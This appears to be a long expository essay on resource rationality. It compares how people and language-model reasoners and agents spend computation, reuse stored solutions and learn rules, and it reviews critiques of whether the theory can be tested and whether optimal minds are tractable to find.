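Most people who read about the fortress had a solution to the tumour problem in memory and did not use it. A computer can search thousands of stored solutions in a moment, so AI systems might seem better able than people to reuse them. AI systems could also allocate computation well without reusing solutions, if training taught them which problems need long reasoning. A system can have either ability without the other, and researchers have mostly studied them in separate experiments.

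Most of these experiments use language models. A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a similar amount of computation. A reasoning model writes a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The length of the trace is a rough measure of how much computation the model uses on a problem. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers.

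### Changing strategy as a problem grows

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tests whether language models switch strategy when a problem gets bigger. In its variable attribution task, two of several variables determine an outcome through a known logical function, and the model has to find the pair. If the function is AND, for example, the outcome occurs only when both variables are on.

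| Trial | A | B | C | D | Outcome | Pairs still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | off | on | yes | AB, AD, BD |
| 2 | on | off | on | on | no | AB, BD |
| 3 | off | on | on | on | yes | BD |

A model can test one pair after another against the trials until it finds one that fits, which requires keeping only one pair in memory at a time. It can also go through the trials one by one, as in the last column, and eliminate pairs that don't fit, but then it must keep all the remaining pairs in memory.

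The researchers generated 3,000 problems, 300 for each of ten logical functions, with 3 to 16 variables. They gave these to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking, and to their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 Instruct. All four date from 2025 or earlier. Another language model classified the strategy used in each answer and agreed with human labels on 86% of a test set.

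The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables, but moved towards elimination when there were more, as someone trying to save effort might. The exceptions were XOR, where the outcome occurs if exactly one of the two variables is on, and its opposite, XNOR. On these functions, the DeepSeek models moved less towards elimination, and the Qwen models kept testing pairs almost every time.

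A single XOR trial rules out more pairs on average than an AND trial, so Hu and colleagues' explanation of the exception, that an XOR trial rules out few pairs, is not quite right. Suppose that 8 of 16 variables are on in a trial, and each of the 120 pairs is equally likely to be the right one. If the outcome occurs, AND leaves 28 pairs and XOR leaves 64. If it doesn't occur, AND leaves 92 and XOR leaves 56. On average, AND leaves 77 pairs and XOR leaves 60. But the remaining pairs are harder to keep track of under XOR. After a positive AND trial, they are any two of the eight variables that were on. After a positive XOR trial, each remaining pair has one member from each of two groups of eight, and every further trial divides the groups again. Avoiding elimination may therefore still save effort.

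The evidence for the shift is clearer than the evidence for what causes it. The researchers' best statistical model predicted the choice of strategy from the number of possible pairs and the number of trials. Its pseudo R² was 0.16, where 0 means the model fits no better than one that ignores both variables. Using the number of pairs alone gave 0.147. The statistical model left out the logical function, which clearly mattered for the Qwen models, so some of the unexplained variation is probably systematic.

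The researchers also did not calculate which strategy would have taken fewer tokens on each problem. One indirect sign that switching helped is that the length of DeepSeek-R1's answers grew only in proportion to the number of variables, while the number of pairs rises 40-fold between 3 and 16 variables. A better test would make a model use each strategy on the same problems and compare the lengths of its answers.

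### Whether computation was free in training

Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any explicit reward or penalty for computation, but training can penalise length without anyone intending it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned through GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The usual formula divides the credit for each answer by its length. If a correct answer earns 1 unit of credit, each token earns 0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only 0.001 in one of 1,000. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) both describe the result as a bias. Training favours shorter answers among the correct ones but longer answers among the wrong ones, because each token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty.

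How much this matters is disputed. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the total being divided also grows with length, which complicates the relation. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the effect as slight in GRPO and stronger in a later method, GSPO. This effect also can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary versions of the models shifted strategy too.

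The models may have learned their strategies from people. According to the developers' own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the web pages and books used to train the underlying model contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of worked reasoning. The people who wrote those solutions had limited time and patience, and a model that imitates them could inherit strategies for saving effort without having had any reason to save effort itself. Hu and colleagues themselves suggest that longer reasoning may instead reflect the difficulty of keeping track of intermediate results, not a choice about resources.

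These results show that models adapt to the size and logic of a problem without an explicit penalty for using tokens, but training may still have limited or penalised computation in other ways.

Developers can also set the price openly. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method from 2024 by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a reasoning trace $z$ by

$$R = \log \frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)} - \gamma\, l(z)$$

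Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct answer, $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the trace and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. This is a version of the value of computation. With $\gamma = 0.001$, reasoning that raises the chance of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 is worth up to 1,386 tokens, while reasoning that raises it from 0.9 to 0.99 is worth up to 95. Models trained this way wrote shorter traces for easier problems.

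### Comparing tokens with human thinking time

If models allocate computation as people do, they should write longer traces for problems that take people longer. Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT compared models and people on seven kinds of problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles from ARC took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

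Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report correlations between the number of tokens in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and human response times. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a kind of problem, which means that response times account for about a third of the variation in trace length among problems of the same kind. The correlation across kinds reached 0.97, but this is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven averages.

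The match between human and model thinking effort is weaker for some other tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) describes a study in which 120 people chose which of two explanations better connected the beginning and end of a short story. After controlling for text length, Arthur found correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. The correlation for DeepSeek-V3, which is not specially trained to reason, was 0.20, not reliably lower than DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. For people's responses to made-up words, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports an inconsistent relation for OpenAI's o4-mini and none for DeepSeek-R1.

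Even a strong correlation does not show whether people or models spend effort where it helps. Someone who spends an hour on an impossible puzzle has noticed that it is hard but may have wasted the hour. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, using existing data from people and several open models. On ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. On intuitive reasoning problems, the models' correct traces were about 28% shorter than their wrong ones.

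Wang suggests that people give up when they no longer expect progress, while models keep going. This would make people better at judging the value of further computation, at least on these tasks. But part of the extra time on people's successful attempts went into drawing the answer, and the difference fell by about half when Wang accounted for the number of edits to the grid. In a third task, on relations such as "A is taller than B", separate analyses of people and models found that successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups, although a joint analysis still found a difference between the groups.

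GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers might explain some of the models' persistence. But DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more when it was wrong, so reasoning training is probably not the only cause. Each model attempted each problem only once in these data, so the comparison is between different models rather than between repeated attempts by one model.

### What happens when a model has less room to reason

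Some models have a setting for reasoning effort, which lets researchers vary how much computation they use. Hu and Wang varied it in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six kinds of problem. Changing the setting affected the length of the reasoning traces surprisingly little, and in arithmetic hardly at all. The match with human response times also stayed the same. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works as an upper limit, and that the models learned in training how to divide their effort among problems.

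An upper limit should matter more on problems that need long reasoning. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tested GPT-OSS-120B on 400 ARC puzzles, a task that Hu and Wang had left out. They tried to infer the rule behind each wrong answer. A language model proposed small changes to a program for the correct rule, and the researchers kept a changed program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer.

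| Reasoning effort | Puzzles solved | How much shorter the mistaken rules were |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 51% | 23% |
| High | 72% | 19% |

The last column compares the programs behind wrong answers with those the same procedure produced for correct answers, across 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models sometimes got wrong. People's mistaken rules were also too simple. About a fifth of the mistaken rules the researchers reconstructed fitted at least one of the examples on the screen, often the first ones, as though people had stopped checking once the rule seemed good enough.

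This is some of the most direct evidence that limited computation produces simpler generalisations, because the researchers changed the amount of reasoning and kept the model the same. However, the method reconstructed only about half of people's errors and 54% to 63% of GPT-OSS-120B's, and it could shorten a program but never lengthen it. People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles, so similar pressure to save effort can evidently lead to mistakes in different places.

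### Reasoning that continues after the answer

Models also generate many tokens that do not change their answers. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after reaching their final answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach a correct solution long before they stop, especially in mathematics. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports substantial overthinking in all six models it covers.

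These tokens are not all wasted, because there is no way to be certain beforehand that a model's first answer will stand. Suppose the first answer is right 80% of the time and a check corrects half of the errors. Checking then raises accuracy to 90%, which may well be worth the tokens. But the answer stays the same in 90% of cases, and in those cases the check would look redundant in hindsight.

A fairer way to measure waste is to ask how much accuracy each extra stretch of reasoning adds. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) does this for R1-32B, an older and fairly small model, on difficult science questions:

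| Token limit | Accuracy | Points gained per extra 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4% | |
| 4,000 | 48.2% | 1.7 |
| 6,000 | 52.5% | 1.1 |
| 8,000 | 54.8% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 55.6% | 0.2 |
| 12,000 | 54.9% | −0.2 |
| 16,000 | 53.1% | −0.2 |

The best token limit is 10,000 if only accuracy matters, and 8,000 if every additional 500 tokens must raise accuracy by at least 0.4 points. Beyond 10,000, accuracy falls because the model changes more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. At 16,000 tokens, it made nearly three harmful changes for each helpful one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also peaked at a certain reasoning length, which varied by problem, and concluded that the model could not adjust its reasoning length to match. Newer models may do better.

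### Paying for the same computation again

People often get quicker at counting with practice. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) tested whether language models show anything similar. Letters arrived one at a time in a conversation, and at the end the model had to say which of two letters had appeared more often. The task requires only a running difference, adding one for one letter and subtracting one for the other.

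Seven open models did poorly when they had to answer immediately. They often did no better than guessing, and they relied too heavily on the last few letters. They did much better when they could reason first. In the traces that the researchers inspected, the models went back over the letters and counted them in writing. This took more tokens when there were more letters, and the number of tokens depended much less on how close the two counts were.

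The task itself partly explains that pattern. An exact answer requires going through most of the letters, even when one is well ahead. If the final count is 24 to 16, the leader is not certain to win until it has appeared 21 times. It is more revealing that the models had to write out the whole count on every trial instead of amortising it.

Xue and colleagues also had the models play ten games in a row, answering without reasoning and being told after each game only whether they were right. The models became more confident but less accurate. A little feedback did not teach them to count directly, but this is a weak test of what practice can do, because the models' internal connections stayed fixed, whereas people's brains change as they practise. Xue and colleagues did not test people on the task. None of their models uses more than 12 billion parameters per token, so stronger models might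 count directly.

Further training can reduce the computation a model does in its reasoning trace. DatologyAI, a company that develops methods for selecting training data, trained a small model on concise, correct answers to questions about images. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this model averaged about 30 tokens per answer, compared with 1,284 for Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model of the same size. The concise model was 69.1% accurate and Qwen3.5-4B was 70.4% accurate, but the concise model used about a thirty-fifth of the computation per correct answer. Each model got some questions right that the other got wrong, so short answers did not fully replace reasoning. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the comparison shows that a model does not need long reasoning for every question.

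### Replaying the steps of an earlier solution

Training on many problems could give a model a general policy for dividing effort, much as people seem to learn which strategy suits a long menu. The model would not need to recall any particular problem. Reusing a particular solution is a separate idea that AI researchers worked on long before language models existed.

In case-based reasoning, which developed in the early 1980s, a program stores past problems with their solutions. Given a new problem, it retrieves the most similar old one, adapts the solution, and stores the result for later use. A program that plans meals could create a chicken recipe by altering a stored beef recipe.

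In the 1980s, Jaime Carbonell proposed derivational analogy, which stores the reasoning behind a solution as well as the solution itself. This reasoning includes the subgoals, the options rejected and the reasons for each choice. In the early 1990s, he and Manuela Veloso built the method into a planning program called PRODIGY. The program replays the old steps on a new problem and checks whether the reason for each still holds. If it does, the program skips the search that the step originally took; otherwise it searches again.

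At home, the commuter takes the train because the station is close and the trains are fairly reliable. If she copies this solution in a new city, she takes the train there too. If she replays her reasoning instead, she uses the old problem to decide what to check. She finds out how far the station is and how often trains run, and she walks if the trains are too unreliable.

This resembles the proposal that people choose computations by analogy more closely than copying a solution does. Choosing computations this way could also save effort. In the old city she may have considered cycling, taxis and a lift from a colleague before she found the comparison that mattered, and she doesn't have to repeat that search.

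### How language-model agents store solutions

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by operating apps. Its internal connections usually stay fixed while people use it, so designers give it a memory outside the model. After a task, the system saves some text or code. Before or during a later task, it retrieves entries that resemble the new situation and adds them to what the model reads.

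Systems differ in what they save. According to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Reflexion keeps comments on earlier attempts, ExpeL keeps lessons from successes and failures, and Agent Workflow Memory keeps general procedures. The paper's own system stores runnable code. Dynamic Cheatsheet stores reusable strategies so that the model repeats less reasoning, according to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026). *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) describes a general move from remembering what happened to reusing knowledge of how to act, which is roughly the step Carbonell took from storing solutions to storing reasoning.

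Designers also try to make memories abstract. The system in *Memory as Belief* (2026) instructs a language model to write down a rule, a method of calculation or a check, leaving out the final answer and generalising names and numbers specific to the old problem. Nagy and colleagues propose that people make their memories abstract gradually, as when their idea of a key stops including metal and teeth.

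Stored experience can improve an agent's results. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had agents extract one to three lessons from each task and merge them into guidelines. They tested this on AppWorld, where agents carry out errands across simulated apps. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more tasks with its full set of 191 guidelines. The best number of guidelines depended on the model, and a strong model kept improving as the researchers added more.

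Memories can help an agent complete more tasks without saving computation, because the agent has to read them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes 25 steps of 6,000 tokens each, or 150,000 tokens in all. Remembered guidelines of 4,000 tokens shorten the task to 20 steps, but the agent rereads them at every step. Each step now uses 10,000 tokens, so the total rises to 200,000.

A system can use less computation by choosing when to consult its memory. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) presents MEMCON, a controller that learns from success and failure when to retrieve memories. According to the paper, an agent needs little retrieval early on, when it has few memories, but should reuse whole plans for recurring goals and search again with different words when it gets stuck. With GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025, MEMCON raised average success by 2.6 to 4.2 points over another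 memory system, G-Memory, and reduced the text the model had to read by 10.9% to 24.1%.

This resembles Lieder and Griffiths's account of how people learn to choose strategies, with retrieval as one of the options. But the saving is in tokens read rather than tokens of reasoning, and it is relative to a system that also used memory. To show that analogy saves thinking, researchers would have to compare agents that solve a problem from scratch with agents that retrieve a solution, and count all the tokens each agent reads and writes.

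### When a stored solution does harm

Retrieving a stored procedure can make an agent fail a problem it could otherwise solve. *STRATA* (2026) describes a case from ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, where the task was to find a living thing. An agent without memory solved it. When a memory system called Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, the agent using it followed the procedure word for word and scored −100 with one underlying model and −80 with another.

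An agent can carry out a concrete procedure directly, which helps when the procedure fits the task but can do harm when it doesn't. Abstract advice has a weaker effect in both cases. To reduce the harm, *STRATA* links procedures with opposite goals, so that retrieving one also brings up a warning about the other. With links placed by an automatic rule, the average ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to 96.7. This works only if a person or a rule can recognise the relevant opposites in advance.

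Coding agents have the same difficulty. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined tasks that an agent failed when given memories from other kinds of work but solved without them. Some memories looked relevant but had the wrong structure, which led the agent to false assumptions. In other cases, the agent applied a generally good practice where it did not belong, or trusted a superficial check it had used before. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that neither relevance nor past success guarantees that a memory will help.

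Such failures resemble those of people who retrieve an old problem because of its surface features. Many agents search their memories for text with a similar meaning, but two tasks with opposite goals can have nearly the same description. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* recommends that language researchers focus more on relations and less on similarity between the things mentioned. *LifeMem* (2026) takes a step in this direction by grouping past tasks with similar workflow structures before extracting skills from them.

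A memory can also be correct when the agent stores it and wrong later. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows Anthropic's Opus 5 through a game in which two markers have to meet. The horizontal controls reverse at one level and again at the next. In all three runs, the agent carried the old direction into the first reversed level and had to correct it. In two runs, it then rewrote its program to make the direction a parameter set at each level. At the next level, it tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, it only replaced the old value with the new one, and it made the same mistake again.

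The successful repair replaced a stored answer with a question that the agent answers again in each level, much as derivational analogy does. The agent could not have learned to do this from the first level alone, because the direction there was always to the right. It needed a second case to discover which part of its solution could vary, just as people extract a general plan more often after comparing two stories.

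Compression can discard the wrong information. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved all of a set of ARC puzzles without any memory, then condensed correct solutions to the same puzzles into written notes. With the notes, it failed on 46% of those puzzles. Since the original solutions were correct, the failures came from rewriting them. A summary that omits a detail or states a rule too broadly can be worse than no summary, because the model may rely on it instead of re-examining the puzzle.

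### What people and networks learn from the same examples

Whether a learner stores answers or a general method may depend on what it practises. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) compared 530 people with transformers, the kind of network behind language models. These transformers had only two layers and had learned no language.

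On each trial, the learner saw seven pictures and seven numbers in a ring and had to give the number that went with one of the pictures. The right number was always three places clockwise from that picture. A learner could discover this rule or memorise which number belonged to each picture. Nobody told the participants about either method.

The researchers varied how often pictures repeated. Some learners saw all pictures equally often, while others saw a few pictures much more often than the rest. In the most uneven condition, a single picture took up more than 90% of trials. The researchers then used new pictures to test whether learners had learned the rule, and tested memory using old pictures whose surroundings gave no clue.

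| People's training | New pictures (needs the rule) | Old pictures (needs memory) |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Most uneven | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The transformers showed almost the same pattern, and the change came at a similar degree of unevenness in both groups. Learners that save effort would be expected to behave this way, since memorising is easy when the same few questions recur and a rule is worth finding when they don't. But the networks had no explicit penalty for effort, and the experiment did not vary how much spare memory people had.

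People learned better when varied examples came early, but the transformers did not. The order of examples also affected people in the magic egg experiments.

A 2025 comparison of people and language models learning from the same unfamiliar material points to a related difference. People generalised well, and those who did best had worked out an efficient representation of the material without being asked to. Language models that received further training on the material largely failed to generalise. With the material in their prompt, they did as well as the people who had not formed such a representation, and adding an efficient representation to the prompt brought them level with the people who had. The models could therefore use a good representation but did not produce one unprompted. Later models may do so. The Opus 5 agent that replaced a fixed direction with a blank had at least begun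 to, though only after its first version failed.

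## Whether the theory can be tested and whether its optimum can be reached

The transformers that learned which number went with each picture behaved as though they were saving effort, although their training had no explicit penalty for effort. People's behaviour could also look like a good use of limited resources but have another cause. To test this, researchers need to know what behaviour would count against the theory, which is hard to say if they can set the penalties for using resources after seeing the results.

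### Choosing costs to fit the behaviour

Suppose the restaurant customer looks at three dishes on a long menu and orders the best of them. Each dish is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 points to her, and she decides beforehand how many to look at. The best of two dishes is worth 6.67 points on average, the best of three 7.5 and the best of four 8. If the time spent on each dish subtracts 0.6 points, she should look at three, because the third adds 0.83 points and the fourth only 0.5.

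Another researcher could assume that the diner's time is worth nothing, but that she can hold only three dishes in mind to compare them. Looking at three is then the best she can do. A researcher could also assume she has learned that restaurants list their best dishes first. Each of these assumptions makes the same behaviour optimal. If she had looked at five dishes, a researcher could have reduced the assumed penalty for looking at each dish to 0.3 points, or assumed that she can hold five in mind.

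*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) gives two models of belief polarisation. This happens when people who disagree see the same evidence and end up further apart. In one model, using a more complex program to decide lowers a person's utility. In the other, people are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. Polarisation can be rational in both. The paper presents this as a success and suggests that other biases might be explained in the same way. But polarisation alone doesn't show which limit people have, or whether either limit causes it.

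Other researchers raised this problem in commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article. Bates, Sims and Jacobs point out that modellers assume a limit on time when they study decisions, on storage when they study memory, and on the number of variables when they study reasoning. They think this freedom invites just-so stories, and they propose using one kind of limit everywhere, the number of bits a person can store or transmit. Lieder and Griffiths reply that there are different kinds of limit, since a person may represent a problem well and still lack the time to compute with it. They would rather require evidence for each limit a modeller assumes.

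Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus object that if any feature of the brain can count as a limit, it means nothing to say that people do their best within their limits. They also list failures that seem hard to excuse, such as parachutists who forgot to pull their ripcords and people who can recognise hundreds of old schoolmates but forget where they parked three hours ago.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that a strategy can be the best available on average and still sometimes fail badly, as quick thinking does on the bat-and-ball problem. They also suggest that human memory is better suited to problems that mattered during evolution, such as navigation and social life, than to modern ones such as memorising long numbers. This second answer is less convincing without independent evidence about those problems, because the modeller can choose the environment to fit the behaviour. It also doesn't readily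 explain why people forget where they parked, since finding a car is a navigation problem.

### Whether the method can show that people are rational

Under Lieder and Griffiths's procedure, researchers revise the assumed operations and costs when a model fits badly, and try again. In another commentary, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev (2020) argues that a good fit reached this way cannot show that people are rational. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities an experimenter has told them. A modeller can explain this as the best decision for someone whose brain distorts probabilities, but people might instead represent the probabilities fairly accurately and then decide badly. To tell these explanations apart, Rahnev wants models with every number fixed in advance, and he says very few papers test such models.

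He also argues that a good result in the laboratory would be weak evidence about ordinary life, because laboratory tasks are about the simplest that people ever face and people regularly fall short of the optimum even there. He adds that working out the truly rational strategy would require describing every environment that a person and her ancestors had experienced, which nobody can do.

Rahnev still thinks the method is useful. An adult will probably sprint if asked to run 60 metres and jog if asked to run 1,000 metres. She is unlikely to jog at exactly the best pace, but measuring how quickly her muscles tire would help us understand her speed better.

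Lieder and Griffiths agreed with most of this. They replied that they assume optimality to search efficiently through the endless mechanisms that might produce a behaviour, and that successful predictions show only that the assumption is useful. They had claimed more in parts of their article, for example that "people's decision-mechanisms appear to be surprisingly resource-rational".

The more modest position is easier to defend, but it can't support the claim that people generalise as they do *because* this makes good use of their resources. For instance, the theory helped Lieder and Griffiths find evidence that people choose strategies based on features of the problem. That evidence doesn't show whether people choose about as well as a limited mind could, which depends on what their limits actually are.

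### What researchers can learn from a mismatch

A person and an optimal model can reach the same right answer in different ways. If they make the same unusual mistake, that is better evidence that they work in the same way, just as two students giving the same wrong answer in an exam is better evidence of cheating than their giving the same right one. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, argues from this comparison that optimal models are most useful where people depart from them. A researcher works out the best possible behaviour, looks for a regular departure from it, and identifies a limit that would explain the departure. She then works out the best behaviour for someone with that limit and looks for further departures.

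Astronomers found Neptune in a similar way. Uranus did not move quite as Newton's law predicted, so they kept the law and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be.

Fleig-Goldstein's main example from psychology is how people sort things into categories. In Anderson's analysis, an ideal learner who wants to know which insects sting would consider every way of grouping the insects she has seen. There are 115,975 ways to group ten insects and about 52 trillion ways to group 20. Anderson therefore supposed that people keep only the most probable grouping after each new insect.

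Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro thought this choice was arbitrary and compared several shortcuts. One of them, the particle filter, keeps a fixed number of groupings and draws them at random, favouring the more probable ones. With 100 groupings it came fairly close to the ideal, but it matched people best with only one. That version reproduced two ways in which people departed from the ideal. Their answers depended on the order of the examples, and about 10% of them chose a grouping to which the ideal learner gave a probability of 10%.

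Thomas Icard then asked why people would keep only one grouping. In his simulations, keeping ten worked better, but going from one to two gained only 1% to 2% of the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. If the effort of keeping a second grouping outweighs that gain, keeping one is best. Always keeping the most probable grouping also did slightly better than drawing one at random. Icard suggests that the brain is naturally noisy and that removing the noise would take energy. By his figures, removing it would be worthwhile only if the energy required were worth less than 2% to 3% of the same difference.

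These numbers are calculated by assuming that people behave optimally, not by measuring the costs. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this and says the next step is to test whether including the costs in models of other behaviour improves their predictions. After calculating from Uranus's orbit where an unseen planet should be, astronomers could look for it with a telescope. They also proposed a planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist, and a new theory of gravity explained the irregularity. A mismatch between a model and people's behaviour could likewise mean that people do not use their resources well.

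In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defines a constraint as anything in a person's psychology that makes her do worse at a task. By this definition everyone is resource-rational, and no result could show otherwise. Researchers can still be wrong about which constraints people have.

On this view, researchers should start with as few constraints as possible, because models with fewer constraints are easier to refute. A single clear mistake refutes the claim that someone always computes probabilities exactly. The claim that someone's memory limits them is much harder to refute, because however well they do, a harder problem might still show the limit. Fleig-Goldstein proves that a researcher who always prefers the least constrained model that fits the data will eventually reach the true one and then keep it. The proof requires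 that the candidate models can be put in a suitable order, and it doesn't establish how long the search will take. Researchers also can't use this rule to rank a model of a person with little memory against a model of one with little energy, because neither model includes all the other's constraints.

This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it gives up much of what made the theory interesting. One of the constraints in Fleig-Goldstein's example is taking too few samples given the energy available, which most people would call using resources badly. If that counts as a constraint, "resource-rational" no longer distinguishes someone who thinks for a sensible length of time from someone who stops too soon.

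### What a strong test needs

The explanations of the customer's behaviour predict different behaviour once her situation changes. The table shows how many dishes she should look at if looking at each one takes time worth 0.6 points, and if she instead has unlimited time but can remember only three dishes.

| Situation | Limited time | Limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 3 | 3 |
| Dishes are worth 0 to 20 points instead of 0 to 10 | 5 | 3 |
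| Each dish takes twice as long to look at | 2 | 3 |
| She has to remember a phone number meanwhile | 3 | Fewer than 3 |

(The last row assumes that remembering the number doesn't slow her down.) An experimenter who varied the resources in this way could find that one or both explanations were wrong. The experiments that loaded people's working memory are valuable for this reason, and the results of the allergist task did go against the simplest version of the theory.

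Researchers can also compare people who already differ in their resources. In their commentary, Bejjanki and Aslin recommend studying children, whose limits are fairly easy to estimate. Children under about eight to twelve are often worse than they should be at combining what they see with what they already know. But Bejjanki and Aslin found that six- and seven-year-olds combined the two as well as adults when the task was simpler, which suggests that they had the ability but lacked the resources to use it in complex tasks. Such comparisons provide weaker evidence than an experiment, since children also differ from adults in what they know and want.

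A second requirement is to measure the costs separately from the behaviour they explain. If researchers calculated from the customer's reading speed and the value of her time that looking at a dish costs her only 0.1 points, she should look at nine dishes, and limited time would not explain why she stopped at three. Lieder's pilot studies of sorting came close to meeting this requirement, but Sims's analysis of perceptual errors did not meet it.

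Measuring the mental resources each process uses is difficult because even a simple task involves perception, memory and movement at once. Another commentator, Cvetomir Dimov, thinks researchers need a model of the whole mind to separate them. He recommends starting from ACT-R, a computer model that grew out of Anderson's work and has been applied to hundreds of tasks. Lieder and Griffiths like the idea but expect such models to leave out some of the relevant limits.

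Lieder and Griffiths say that when modellers have to estimate a cost from behaviour, they should judge the model by how well it predicts things it was not designed to explain. Zhou and colleagues ran such a test when they predicted how people would continue a melody. A model of anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to a starting number, is a less clear case. It assumes that people adjust the starting number step by step and stop early to save time. It also explains why paying people for accuracy reduces the bias when they think of the starting number themselves, but not when an experimenter supplies it. Psychologists already knew about this finding when the model was built, so explaining it shows that the model has some breadth, but does not count as a prediction.

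The task should also reward the best strategy clearly more than a simple habit, which Callaway and colleagues' first route-planning experiment did not.

### Why the best mind is hard to find

Even if researchers knew all the costs, they still wouldn't know how people came to have good strategies. Lieder and Griffiths answer that evolution, development and learning found them. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that the difficulty then becomes explaining how those processes could find them.

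Their argument uses the theory of computational complexity, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, $n$. A problem is tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$. For a problem of size 60, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 3,600, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs more than a billion billion. If any NP-hard problem were tractable, so would be a huge family of other problems, including many kinds of scheduling, for which nobody has found a tractable method. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem is tractable.

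Rich and colleagues describe evolution's task as finding a mind $C$ that meets two conditions:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} m\big(C(p(s)),\, s\big) \ge v_{\min} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{cost}(C) \le d_{\max}$$

$S$ is the set of $|S|$ situations the organism may face. The organism perceives situation $s$ as $p(s)$ and responds with the action $C(p(s))$, which the function $m$ scores from 0 to 1. The average score must be at least $v_{\min}$, and the resources the mind uses must not exceed $d_{\max}$. For simplicity, Rich and colleagues treat perception as given. They note that having to evolve it as well could not make the task easier.

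The source of the difficulty can be seen in a small invented case, in which an animal faces six situations and has room for two rules, each of which tells it what to do in three situations. The four possible rules cover situations {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 5}. Only the first two together cover all six. With unlimited room, the animal could store the right action for each situation. Because room is limited, whether a rule is worth having depends on which others the animal has.

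With four rules it is easy to try every pair, but with 100 rules and room for ten, there are about 17 trillion possible sets. A clever method might skip nearly all of them, so the number of sets alone does not prove that the search is intractable. Rich and colleagues instead use Exact Cover by 3-Sets, a well-known NP-hard problem that involves choosing groups of three so that each item appears exactly once. They show how to translate any instance of this problem quickly into a problem of finding a resource-rational mind. A tractable method for finding the mind would therefore also give a tractable method for Exact Cover by 3-Sets.

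They prove the same for two rival theories, one that treats the mind as a toolbox of rules of thumb and one that treats it as a large collection of specialised parts. The classically rational mind, however, is tractable to find, because the same short program works in every environment. It goes through every possible action and chooses the best, though running it would take impossibly long.

### Whether good enough is good enough

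Rich and colleagues say the problem remains intractable in general even if evolution doesn't need to find the best mind. Their definition already allows for this, since $v_{\min}$ can be well below the best possible score. They also consider the reply that evolution works by chance and has no goal, but random search is still subject to the limits of tractable computation. They argue that adding cultural evolution doesn't help either.

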